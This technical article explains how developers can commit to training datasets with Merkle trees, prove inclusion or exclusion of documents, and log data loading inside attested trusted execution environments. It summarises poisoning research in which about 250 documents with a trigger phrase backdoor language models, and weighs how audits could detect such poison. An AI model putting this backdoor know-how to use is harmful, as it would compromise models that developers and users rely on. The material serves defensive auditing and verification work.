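# Merkle commitments to training datasets and sample-level logging of data loading

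## Hash trees, attested code and the path of training data

A Merkle commitment to a training dataset is one short number that a developer computes from every item in the dataset and publishes before training a model on it. After that, the developer cannot replace a document undetected, and can prove to an outsider that a particular document was in the dataset from the start. In sample-level logging, the program that feeds data to the model records which documents went into each training step.

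Both mechanisms are meant for people outside the company, who usually have no evidence beyond the developer's own claim that it trained only on licensed text or left out some dangerous material. In *PAL\*M*, a framework for proving facts about large generative models, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point to rules such as the EU's AI Act, which call for evidence about training procedures and the origin of data. They add that this evidence is hard to provide when the dataset or the model is confidential.

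### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes for the widely used function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives one that looks unrelated to the first. Because there are far more possible inputs than hashes, some different inputs must share a hash. Security depends on nobody being able to find such a pair, called a collision. For SHA-256, the generic search takes about 2¹²⁸ computations, which is more than any computer can do. It is also infeasible to recover an input from its hash, except by guessing inputs and hashing each guess.

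Hashes make commitments possible. The committer publishes a value *c* that depends on some data *m*, and later opens the commitment by revealing *m*, so that others can recompute *c* and compare. Cryptographers ask two things of such a scheme:

- **Binding:** the committer cannot find different data *m′* that also opens *c*. After publication, it cannot change its mind.
- **Hiding:** *c* reveals nothing about *m* before the opening.

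A plain hash, *c* = H(*m*), is binding because opening it to a different message would require a collision. It hides *m* only when nobody can guess *m*. For example, a newspaper that suspects a developer of using its articles can hash its own copy of an article and compare the result with any single-document hash the developer discloses. The usual remedy is to add a secret random value *r* of fixed length and publish *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ joins the two strings. Without *r*, the newspaper can't check its guess. The scheme stays binding because an opening must reveal both *r* and *m*.

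A developer can commit to a whole corpus (the collection of data from which a training run draws) with a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The developer hashes each sample separately, where a sample is any unit with its own entry in the tree, such as a document or an image, and then combines the hashes step by step into a single value, the root. Checking one document then doesn't require the entire corpus, as it would if the corpus were hashed as one file.

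Binding means only that, from the moment of publication, the commitment fixes whatever data the developer chose to hash. The developer can still commit to one corpus and train on another. Whether it did so depends on which data was loaded from disk and fed to the model during training.

### From storage to the GPU

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models take as input, from 15 billion documents. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the corpus takes up about 60 terabytes. It is stored on disks or in a storage service, and a program called the data loader feeds it to the model piece by piece.

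The loader first chooses which sample to read, then reads it. Training code commonly chooses at random because a fixed order can bias the model, and Chantasantitam and colleagues note that popular training libraries do this by default. When a corpus is too big for memory, libraries often map its files into the program's address space, and the operating system fetches a record from disk only when the program accesses it. A document's bytes may therefore arrive from disk moments before the model uses them, long after the developer published any hash of them.

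The loader may then normalize the text, shorten it and drop damaged items. Next, a tokenizer replaces the text with a list of integers, each standing for one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Many developers do this preparation once, before the run, and have the loader read files of integers instead of text.

Documents differ in length, but the model takes sequences of equal length, so the loader joins documents and cuts the result into equal sequences. In the run above, a sequence has 8,192 tokens, enough for about eight average documents. The loader groups 2,048 sequences into a batch, which the training program uses for one update of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). One batch holds about 16.8 million tokens from some 17,000 documents. The run contains about 1.83 billion sequences and 894,000 batches.

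Finally, the loader or the training program copies each batch from main memory to the GPU, the processor that does the training arithmetic. The GPU computes how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, and the weights change slightly.

An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. If a run lasts several epochs, the model trains on each document several times, usually with the documents in a new order each epoch. Long runs can fail, so developers save checkpoints at intervals. A checkpoint is a stored copy of the weights, normally with whatever else the program needs to resume, such as the loader's position in the data.

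### Trusted execution environments and signed reports

All of this takes place on the developer's own machines, and the owner of an ordinary machine controls what it does. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter, provided the hardware's protections are not broken. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an encryption engine that encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it, which protects the data even from a compromised operating system.

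Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX held a single program. Confidential virtual machines suit training better, since they put a complete virtual computer, including an ordinary operating system, inside the protected area. AMD sells this technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key, which the processor's memory controller applies to everything the machine stores in its private memory. The host's hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and gives them processor time, can still stop a confidential virtual machine at any time, but it cannot read the data in its private memory.

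An outsider needs to know which program is running in the TEE, and secrecy alone does not show this. The hardware therefore makes a launch measurement, a hash of the code and configuration that the host loads when the TEE starts. Intel (2025) specifies the steps for TDX, which begin with an empty 48-byte SHA-384 digest. Each memory page that the host adds to the new virtual machine contributes its address to the digest, and pages with meaningful content also contribute that content, in 256-byte pieces. A closing command then fixes the digest, after which the host cannot add more initial pages. Changing even one instruction in a measured page changes the measurement.

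TDX also has four registers for software that starts later, in layers, such as an operating system and then an application. They begin at zero, and code inside the virtual machine can only extend them:

new value = SHA384(old value ‖ *x*)

No command sets a register to a chosen value, so its final content depends on every *x* and their order. Extending with A and then B gives a different result from extending with B and then A.

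Outside parties receive the measurement in an attestation report, which is digitally signed with a key from the hardware maker's chain of keys. The report's main contents are similar on both platforms.

| Content | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes | MRTD, 48 bytes | Firmware, at launch |
| Running measurements | no such field | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Code inside the virtual machine, by extension only |
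| Free field | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | Code inside the virtual machine |
| Rules for the virtual machine | POLICY | ATTRIBUTES | Host, at launch |

According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), code in the virtual machine fills the report's free field by sending a request with 64 bytes it chooses, which the firmware copies into the report without interpreting them. The request travels over an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor cannot alter it unnoticed. The host can also request a report about the virtual machine, but the firmware then fills the field with zeros and marks the report as host-requested. An owner who controls the host therefore cannot write its own value there from outside the virtual machine.

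On AMD machines, the signing key comes either from secrets unique to the chip or, as the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* explains, from seeds that AMD allocates to a cloud provider. Intel adds a step. The processor first authenticates the report with a key that never leaves the processor, so only the same machine can check it. A separate trusted component then turns the report into a "quote" with a signature that anyone can verify.

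According to Intel's Linux driver header (2022), a typical use of the free field is to hold a nonce, a one-time number that the checking service supplies so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The field's 64 bytes can also hold a hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues use the field for the requested operation, the checker's challenge and hashes of the inputs and outputs. If these values don't fit, the code can put a hash of them in the field and send the values alongside the report.

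If the field contains a value *v*, the signature shows that code with a known measurement supplied *v* on genuine hardware, but not that *v* is true. If the code hashes a file it has just read and puts the result in the field, *v* is good evidence about that file. If the code copies *v* from a settings file on the owner's disk, the signature is still valid, but *v* is worthless as evidence. An outsider therefore has to read the source code, build it, and check that the build gives the measurement in the report. An attested loader is a data loader that runs in a TEE and whose measurement an outsider has checked in this way.

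The GPU needs its own protection because the batch has to leave the processor to reach it. Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's H100, which has a confidential mode. The virtual machine encrypts or signs the data with session keys it shares with the GPU, then places the data in an unprotected staging buffer. The GPU fetches the data and checks or decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Counters advance with every transfer to prevent old messages from being replayed. The GPU also signs a report on its firmware and configuration, which the virtual machine should check before sending the GPU any data.

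In their examination on a single GPU, the researchers found that some control messages between the processor and GPU left their bookkeeping fields unencrypted. An attacker on the host could change these fields to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers could not assess transfers through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming layer and the normal route for training batches, because the software is closed. This is a reason for some caution about the final transfer to the GPU, but it is not evidence of a vulnerability there.

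### Who has to convince whom

The two main parties are the developer, which owns the machines, the data and the model, and the verifier, which sees only hashes and signed reports. The verifier may be a regulator, a customer or an auditor. It has to trust the chip makers, which supply the reference values for genuine hardware and firmware.

In the threat model of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the adversary controls the host and can change anything outside the protected area, including disks, other virtual machines and network messages. A loader may hash a file and read it again later, and the adversary can replace the file in between. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Moving the entire corpus into protected memory would prevent it, but Chantasantitam and colleagues tested on a machine with 128 gigabytes of protected memory, and a 60-terabyte corpus is nearly 500 times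 as large.

Confidential computing was developed to protect a cloud customer's virtual machine from the owner of the hardware it runs on. Here the developer controls both the hardware and the virtual machine, and might cheat through either. For example, it could start the virtual machine in a debugging mode that lets the host read and change its memory. The attestation report records this setting in its POLICY or ATTRIBUTES field, and the verifier must reject any report that shows debugging is allowed.

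Physical attacks are harder to dismiss. The research does not support the vendor's claim, repeated on the RAND page, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as devices inserted on the memory bus, from what their system defends against, and Gu and colleagues exclude opening the chip package to probe its wiring. These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud company with many customers to lose, but much less so when the suspect has the machines in its own building and years to work on them. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude side channels, where timing or similar traces leak secrets, and a leaked signing key would let a developer forge reports. Chip makers repair flaws as researchers find them. AMD's January 2025 specification, for example, added a check for memory addresses that overlap when they should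 not. Reports include firmware versions, so a verifier can at least refuse machines without the latest repairs.

A smaller example has a corpus of eight documents, d0 to d7, each of which exactly fills one training sequence. The loader reads them in batches of two, so an epoch in storage order consists of (d0, d1), (d2, d3), (d4, d5) and (d6, d7). A checkpoint after the second batch depends on d0 to d3 but not on later documents. The developer publishes the root over all eight documents, starts the loader in a confidential virtual machine and sends the verifier a signed report with the expected launch measurement.

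Suppose that before the third batch, the developer overwrites d5 on the disk with other text, makes the loader receive d4 twice, or adds a ninth document that the root doesn't cover. The published root and the launch measurement are unchanged, and the signature on the report is still valid. What can the verifier conclude about the data from these three facts?

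## What a hash tree over a corpus proves

Ralph Merkle devised the hash tree in the 1970s to make digital signatures practical. In his scheme, each signed message used up one public value, so signing a million messages required a million values, and the recipient of any message had to confirm that its value was genuine. The recipient could store the whole list, but Merkle wanted a method that needed little memory (*Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems*, 1979). He hashed the values in pairs, hashed the results in pairs, and so on until one hash was left. The recipient stores only that hash and can check any value on the list against it.

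A verifier with a developer's root likewise can't tell from the root, the launch measurement and the signature what the loader read after the developer tampered with the disk. But the verifier can use the root to check any single document, including the copy of d5 that the loader received.

### Building the tree and checking d5

The developer first hashes each of the eight documents, which gives h0 to h7. It then joins each pair of neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, for example h01 = H(h0 ‖ h1), which leaves four values. Another round gives h0123 and h4567, and hashing those two together gives the root.

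To show that d5 is in the tree, the developer sends the document, its position and three sibling hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The verifier computes

h5 = H(d5)

h45 = H(h4 ‖ h5)

h4567 = H(h45 ‖ h67)

root = H(h0123 ‖ h4567)

and accepts d5 if the last value equals the published root. The three siblings are the inclusion proof. The position determines the side on which each sibling goes. In binary, 5 is 101, and reading from the right, a 1 puts the sibling on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. The proof therefore confirms the document's position as well as its content.

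Merkle's example also has eight values and needs three hashes to check one. He first had the sender transmit both hashes at every level, then pointed out that the receiver can compute half of them.

If the loader received a changed d5, the calculation gives a different root and the check fails. The ninth document is not in the tree, so the developer cannot produce a proof for it. The repeated d4 passes because d4 is in the tree. Only a record of what the loader read would reveal the repetition.

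### Why a false proof requires a collision

Suppose the developer could produce valid proofs for two different documents at position 5 under the same root. The verifier can compare the two calculations from the root down. If the inputs to the last hash differ, the developer has found a collision, because both calculations end in the same root. If the inputs are the same, both calculations contain the same h4567, and the verifier repeats the comparison one level down. The documents at the bottom differ, so at some level the verifier must find different inputs with the same output.

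Making a false proof is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision in the hash function. Merkle gave a similar argument but put "proof" in quotation marks, because a rigorous version had to wait for advances in complexity theory. There is still no proof that collisions in SHA-256 are hard to find, and confidence in the function comes from many years of failed attempts to find one.

Merkle also worried about attackers who have many targets. For the 100-bit hashes he used, he calculated that an attacker who only has to match any one of 2⁴⁰ hashed values needs about 2⁶⁰ attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The tree for the 15-billion-document corpus contains about 30 billion hashes, or roughly 2³⁵. With SHA-256, this reduces the search for a matching input from 2²⁵⁶ attempts to 2²²¹, which makes no practical difference.

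That tree has 34 levels of hashing above its leaves, because the number of leaves is between 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) and 2³⁴ (about 17.2 billion). An inclusion proof contains up to 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,088 bytes, which is about a quarter of the size of an average document. Doubling the corpus would add one 32-byte hash to the maximum proof size.

Storing all the hashes takes about 960 gigabytes, a small amount compared with 60 terabytes of text. The developer can instead discard the lowest ten levels of the tree and keep about one gigabyte, but it then has to read and hash a block of 1,024 documents, about four megabytes of text, for each proof. Merkle proposed the same kind of saving in 1979, recomputing parts of the tree because storing all of it took too much memory.

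### What belongs in a leaf

In a real corpus, a leaf should cover more than the text. One workable format is

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ identifier ‖ source ‖ licence ‖ H(text))

where 0x00 is a single fixed byte and every field of variable length begins with its length. The leaf contains a hash of the text instead of the text itself, so the developer can later disclose a document's source and licence while keeping the text confidential.

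Each record needs a canonical encoding, meaning exactly one way to write it as bytes. Unicode, for example, can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen but have unrelated hashes. Without a fixed rule, a software update may leave an honest developer unable to reproduce its own leaves, and a dishonest developer can blame any failed check on the software.

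The lengths mark where each field ends. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) proposes a hash tree to protect a collection of traffic recordings, with leaves that join the identifier, the label and two file hashes without lengths. This is probably harmless with six known labels, but it would be unsafe with free text. The source "forum1" with the licence "0BSD" would give the same bytes as the source "forum10" with the licence "BSD", so one leaf would fit two different claims about the licence.

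The identifier names the sample in the loading log and in any later dispute. A log that recorded only positions would become ambiguous once the developer built a new tree over a changed corpus. But the identifier cannot replace the text in the hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree whose leaves are hashes of documents, but its training ledger computes the root from a list of document IDs. Unless each ID is itself a hash of the text, a developer could rewrite every document without changing that root.

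The source and licence fields fix the developer's claim about a document's origin, though the claim may still be false. A developer that leaves them out can open the document after a complaint and then choose the most convenient licence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) binds sources, licences and preprocessing to a manifest, and also includes counters that enforce quotas in each epoch.

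Dahme's experiment is good evidence that each leaf should include the sample's label. He relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, about 0.5% of the dataset, and left the audio unchanged. The resulting classifier mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. A tree over the audio files alone would have had the same root before and after the change. The experiment is weak evidence about how few labels an attacker would need to change in a larger dataset, because it used one small network and three training runs, and the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set.

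### Prefixes and the number of leaves

Bitcoin shows why a hash tree needs to treat leaves and inner nodes differently. It commits to each block of transactions with a hash tree, and Bitslog's *Leaf node weakness in bitcoin merkle tree design* (2018) explains that this tree does not distinguish leaves from inner nodes. An inner node is two hashes joined together, 64 bytes in all, so an attacker can create a 64-byte transaction that also works as a pair of hashes, one of which is the hash of a payment that never took place. A lightweight wallet, which stores roots and relies on inclusion proofs for the rest, may then accept a proof of that payment. Bitslog estimated that the attack would require about 3 million US dollars. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* (2025) showed that forged proofs could also remove everyone's voting power in Core Chain, a separate system that relies on Bitcoin's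 proofs.

In a corpus that accepts arbitrary bytes, the attack could take almost no effort. The developer hashes two hidden documents, joins the hashes into a 64-byte string and adds it to the corpus as a document. An auditor who reads every leaf sees 64 bytes of noise there. But the hidden documents have valid inclusion proofs, one level longer than usual, and a loader that doesn't check proof length would accept them.

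The usual fix is to add a one-byte prefix to each leaf and inner node before hashing it. The standard for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, requires these prefixes, and a library's documentation on pkg.go.dev (2025) gives them as 0x00 for leaves and 0x01 for inner nodes. An attacker would then need a hash collision to pass off a leaf as an inner node. In 1979 Merkle suggested varying the hash function more broadly, by the user's name and the position in the tree, though he did so to defend against an attacker with many targets. Bitcoin's newer trees also hash different parts in slightly different ways, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*. Xu and colleagues use no prefixes.

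The developer should also publish the number of leaves, N, with the root, because lists of different lengths can have the same root. When a level of Bitcoin's tree has an odd number of hashes, Bitcoin duplicates the last one. Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, pointed out that the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root. Xu and colleagues use the same rule fourteen years later.

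The problem would also affect the 15-billion-document corpus. Halving 15 billion nine times leaves 29,296,875 hashes, an odd number, and the last hash covers 512 documents. Under the duplication rule, the root would therefore also match a corpus of 15,000,000,512 documents in which those 512 appear twice. A better rule splits the leaves at the largest power of two below N and copies no hashes.

Knowing N also lets the verifier compute how long the proof for each position should be and reject any other length, which is another way to stop the trick with hidden documents. An auditor who samples documents at random needs N too, because it sets the range to sample from. If the developer could understate N, it could keep its worst documents out of the sample by placing them beyond the stated end.

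### Salts

Every inclusion proof discloses hashes of other data. In the small example, opening d5 reveals h4, the hash of d4. If d4 is a short sample, such as a phone number, the recipient can find it by hashing all ten billion possibilities on an ordinary computer. If d4 is a public document, such as the newspaper's article, the recipient can identify it by hashing a copy and comparing the result with h4.

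The remedy is again a secret random value, here called a salt. Every leaf needs its own, because the first opening would expose a salt shared across the corpus. Instead of storing 15 billion salts, the developer can derive each from one secret key and the leaf's position, much as Merkle derived his signing values from one random seed.

If the leaves are salted, an outsider such as the newspaper has to ask the developer for an opening. Xu and colleagues do not salt their document leaves and add a random value only to the commitment to the model's weights. Anyone who sees a sibling hash from their tree can therefore test guesses about the document it was computed from.

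### Proving that a document is absent

The newspaper may want proof that its article is not in the corpus. If the leaves are in storage order, the developer can prove this only by opening every leaf. Sorting the leaves by a key, such as the field H(text), lets the developer prove it by opening far fewer.

Suppose the keys of d0 to d7, shortened to two digits, are 04, 13, 27, 35, 58, 71, 86 and 93, and the article's key is 62. If the article were in the corpus, its leaf would have to lie between d4 and d5. The developer discloses the keys of d4 and d5 and proves that these leaves occupy positions 4 and 5, so no other leaf can lie between them. The two inclusion proofs together form an exclusion proof, which for 15 billion documents takes up at most 2,176 bytes plus the leaf fields.

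The argument assumes that the whole tree is sorted. A developer could place the article out of order, between d0 and d1, and still give the same proof. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence of the ordering, for instance from a program that has read all the leaves. In a sparse Merkle tree, every possible key has a fixed position and unused positions are marked empty, so a misplaced entry cannot support a false exclusion. If the developer also keeps a tree in storage order, a multiset hash can show that both trees contain the same leaves, because the hash does not depend on the order in which a program reads them.

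Exclusion proofs also reveal some of the information that salts protect. The newspaper must compute its article's key without a secret, so the key cannot depend on a salt, and every proof reveals the keys of two neighbouring documents. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) uses zero-knowledge sets, which let someone prove whether an item belongs to a committed set without revealing anything else about the set. In Sharma's protocol, a bank commits to its authorised records, a company commits to its training data, and an auditor checks every training sample against the bank's set.

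Each check adds 20 kilobytes of proof and 4.5 milliseconds of processing, however large the dataset is. Checking 15 billion samples would produce 300 terabytes of proofs and take one processor more than two years, although many processors could share the work. Sharma tested the protocol on credit card records with up to 23 features and designed it for linear and logistic regression models, which are much simpler than language models. The protocol also uses two kinds of commitment to the same training data without proving that they match, which Sharma calls the most important unsolved problem.

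Even a perfect exclusion proof covers only one exact string of bytes. If the developer adds a space to the newspaper's article, or the article is part of a longer web page, the text gets a different key and the proof that the original is absent remains valid. Removing extra spaces and converting everything to lower case before hashing would deal with trivial changes, but no such rule can detect a paraphrase. An exclusion proof is therefore useful against a developer that copied a file without thinking about detection, but of little use against one that expected to be asked about it.

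### Opening documents at random

The root is 32 bytes that look random whether the corpus contains licensed books or stolen medical records. Outsiders learn about the contents only when the developer discloses documents for checking against the root. Xu and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that their root binds the trainer "to the exact dataset used", though they acknowledge elsewhere that their records do not verify the training computation.

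A verifier can ask for a random selection. If a fraction *f* of the documents is objectionable and the verifier opens *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

because each opening misses with probability 1 − *f*. For small *f*, a 95% chance requires about 3/*f* openings, whatever the size of the corpus.

| Objectionable documents among 15 billion | Share *f* | Openings for a 95% chance |
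|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1% | 299 |
| 1.5 million | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.0001% | about 3 million |
| 250 | 0.0000017% | about 180 million |

The verifier, or a public source of randomness, must select the leaves to be opened after the developer has published the root. A developer that knew the positions in advance could put harmless documents there. The verifier must also treat a refusal to open a leaf as a failure, because the developer could have inserted a random 32-byte value in place of a leaf, which it could never open.

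Random openings work well for checking general claims, such as that nearly all of a corpus carries a licence. They are poor at finding rare documents, and a few of those can be enough to do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

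The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the corpus. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poison made up 0.00016% of the data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack and saw increases above 200.

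If 250 poisoned documents were also enough in a corpus of 15 billion, finding one of them with 95% probability would take the 180 million openings in the last row. That is 1.2% of the corpus, or about 0.7 terabytes of text plus 0.2 terabytes of proofs. Computers can easily handle that much data, but people reading one document a minute would need about three million hours. If they recognised only half of the poisoned documents, they would need twice as many openings.

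This figure is uncertain. Applying Souly and colleagues' number to the 15-trillion-token corpus is an extrapolation, because that corpus is nearly 60 times as large as the largest they tested. They studied simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But even if a real attack needed ten times as many documents, the auditor would still have to open 18 million.

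Smaller datasets are much easier to audit. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, the additional training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned samples also matters more than their share. Their largest fine-tuning sets had about 100,000 clean samples. If 250 of 100,000 samples were poisoned, opening about 1,200 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a small team could read that many in a few days.

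### Scanning the whole corpus with attested code

The developer can instead run a scanner over the whole corpus inside a TEE, and the verifier checks the scanner's launch measurement. The scanner reads each document, applies a test that both sides have agreed on, and builds the hash tree as it goes. When it finishes, it puts a hash of its results in the free field of the attestation report. The results include the root, the number of leaves, the exact test and the number of matches. If this root equals the published one, the verifier knows that the scanner read every document the developer committed to.

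To prevent a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, the scanner must hash and test the same copy of each document in protected memory. It needs little memory beyond that, because it can discard each document after testing it, and building the tree in order requires keeping at most one unfinished hash per level, about a kilobyte in all. The same pass can confirm that a sorted tree is in order, which exclusion proofs require.

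Scanning the corpus inside a TEE works far better than random openings for finding rare documents. If the scanner's test recognises all 250 poisoned documents, the scan will find them all, and nobody outside the TEE has to see the rest of the corpus. The verifier can also keep part of its test secret by sending an encrypted list of search terms that only the attested scanner can decrypt.

Finding the poisoned documents then depends on the test. The random tokens that Souly and colleagues used would stand out in a simple statistical check, but a poisoned document in fluent prose might not. They also mention work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn particular responses that never appear in its training data, so searching the data for them would find nothing. False alarms are also a problem at this scale. A test that wrongly flags one document in a million would flag 15,000 harmless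 documents in this corpus, and someone would have to examine them to find the 250 poisoned ones.

In their fine-tuning system, Akgül and colleagues include a related option called "property cards", in which a TEE attests which code ran and with which constants. They argue that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used, and combine them with cryptographic proofs of the training steps. The same caution applies to a scan, because the report covers the documents the scanner read, and a different program may feed data to the model.

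### Publishing the root before the run

All of these guarantees depend on when the developer published the root. Suppose it trains a model on stolen medical records and publishes nothing until someone complains. It can then remove the records from its copy of the corpus, build a tree from what remains and publish the root. All inclusion and exclusion proofs will be valid, and an attested scan will find no medical records, because the tree describes a corpus that the developer put together after training.

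The developer therefore needs a timestamp that it cannot backdate. The simplest way to get one is to send the root to the verifier, who keeps it. If there are many possible verifiers, the developer can use an append-only log, a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. Sharma has both parties post their commitments on a public ledger before training. Dahme suggests git, Certificate Transparency or a blockchain, and has the training program check the root before loading any data and stop if it does not match. Git is a poor choice if the developer controls the repository, because the developer can then rewrite the history and the dates.

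A timestamp shows that the root existed by a certain moment, say noon on 1 March, but not that training began later. A developer could finish its run in February, remove the medical records from the corpus, publish the root of the cleaned version on 1 March and claim to start training the next day. To rule this out, the record of the run has to include something that did not exist before the root was published, such as a random number that the verifier issues that afternoon, and has to link that point in the run to the finished model.

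A developer could also timestamp ten roots for ten versions of its corpus and later present whichever suits it. This is easiest when the timestamps are private, because nobody sees the other nine roots. The published entry should therefore name the training run, and the verifier should accept only one root for each run.

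## How a loader records the samples in each batch

The published root fixes the corpus and the verifier's random number dates the run, but the verifier still can't tell which documents the model was trained on, how often, or in what order. An attested loader can provide this information by keeping a loading log, with one short record for each batch it passes to the training program.

### The fields of a batch record

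In the corpus of eight documents, the records for the second and third batches could look like this:

| Field | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | *u* | *u* |
| Step number | 2 | 3 |
| Corpus root | *R* | *R* |
| Sample references, in order | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Transform and seed | *T*, *s* | *T*, *s* |
| Hash of the batch delivered | H(tokens of d2 ‖ tokens of d3) | H(tokens of d4 ‖ tokens of d5) |
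| Hash of the previous record | H(record 1) | H(record 2) |

The run identifier *u* is the hash of an opening record, which the loader writes before the first batch. The opening record holds whatever stays the same throughout the run, such as the training settings and the verifier's random number. The root appears in every record because a long run may switch to a new version of the corpus.

The sample references are positions in the hash tree. Real sequences contain pieces of several documents, so a real reference may also need to give where each piece starts and ends. *T* is a hash of the code and settings for the transform, which turns stored text into tokens. *s* is the seed for any random choices the transform makes. Anyone who has d4 and d5 can repeat the transform with the same seed, hash the result and compare the hash with record 3.

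The loader should write the record when it hands over the batch, because loaders read ahead and may discard some of what they have read.

The ledger design published by Xu and colleagues records the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, evaluation results and a commitment to the updated weights. It doesn't record how the documents were transformed or a hash of the batch, so an ID in the ledger is not evidence of what text the model received. The trainer may also write entries only at chosen checkpoints, leaving the batches in between unrecorded.

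*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) identifies the data in each batch by its content rather than by its position in a committed corpus. It hashes every stretch of *L* consecutive tokens separately (*L* is 32 in the sample code). An outsider can hash a passage from an article and look for a match anywhere in the run, even in the middle of a longer page, where an exclusion proof for the whole article would be useless. The records also contain fingerprints of the model's weights before and after each update, which a loader can't provide because it handles only the data.

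### Checking each sample as the loader reads it

An entry for d5 is worth little if the disk returned some other text. The loader therefore checks every document just before use:

1. It picks position 5 and copies the document from the disk into protected memory.
2. It computes the root from this copy and the three siblings in its inclusion proof.
3. If the root matches *R*, it tokenizes the same copy and adds 5 to the batch record.

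The loader can read the sibling hashes from the developer's ordinary disk, since a false sibling would only make the check fail. Like the attested scanner, the loader must not read d5 from the disk again after the check.

An overwritten d5 and the ninth document both fail this check. The check also fails if the host returns d4 when the loader requests position 5, because d4 has a valid proof only for position 4. If the loader selects d4 twice, both reads pass, but the record lists position 4 twice.

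For the corpus of 15 billion documents, the loader can keep the upper levels of the tree (about a gigabyte) in protected memory. It then fetches only the ten lowest sibling hashes (320 bytes) with each document.

If a loader skips documents that fail a check, the developer can remove documents from training by damaging their copies on the disk. The loader should either stop or record the skipped position in the log.

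Chantasantitam and colleagues measure each document when the loader samples it, without comparing it with a tree. Their loader hashes the document together with its index and multiplies the results in a finite field. One pass over the small corpus gives

M = h(d0 ‖ 0) · h(d1 ‖ 1) · … · h(d7 ‖ 7)

This is a multiset hash, so shuffling does not change it, but altering d5 or reading d4 in its place would. After two honest passes, the result is M². The method needs no sibling hashes and stores only one number. However, the verifier learns about tampering only at the end, after the model has trained on the altered text, and cannot tell from the number which document or batch was affected.

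### Checking disk blocks with dm-verity

The operating system can also do the checking. According to the Linux kernel documentation, *dm-verity* presents a disk as read-only and checks each block against a hash tree when a program reads it. The read fails if the hashes do not lead up to the expected root hash. In the documentation's example, blocks are 4,096 bytes, so each block of the tree holds 128 SHA-256 hashes and each node has up to 128 children instead of two.

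A 60-terabyte corpus fills about 14.6 billion such blocks, which happens to be close to its number of documents. The hashes take up about 470 gigabytes in five levels. All but the lowest level fit in 3.7 gigabytes of memory.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) also checks data block by block. It is a system for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each organisation supplies its dataset as a disk image with a hash tree. The system checks the blocks as the training task reads them. It includes the tree's root, combined with a random salt, in a hardware-signed record of the task.

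Block checking requires no change to the loader and also protects other files on the disk, such as the tokenizer's vocabulary. But blocks are poorly suited to proving things to outsiders. If d5 begins in the middle of a block, proving that it is on the disk also reveals the end of d4. The tree has no fields for sources or licences and does not support exclusion proofs for documents. Moving a file to another part of the disk changes the root even if every document is the same. The loader still has to write the batch records, because the kernel's checks don't identify which sample a block belongs to.

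Some settings weaken the protection. With the option *check_at_most_once*, the kernel checks a data block only the first time a program reads it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this detects only offline tampering, meaning changes made while the disk is not in use. In a run of two epochs, the developer could overwrite d5 after the first epoch without being detected. Another option, *ignore_corruption*, logs damaged blocks but lets programs read them. The verifier therefore needs a launch measurement that covers these settings and the root hash, for example by covering a kernel command line that contains them.

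An attested program can link the two kinds of tree by reading the disk image once, building the sample tree from it, and putting both roots in one signed report. Chantasantitam and colleagues define a similar attestation to show that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash come from the same dataset. The loader can then rely on block checks during training, while the developer uses the sample tree to answer questions from outsiders.

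### Hash chains and trees of records

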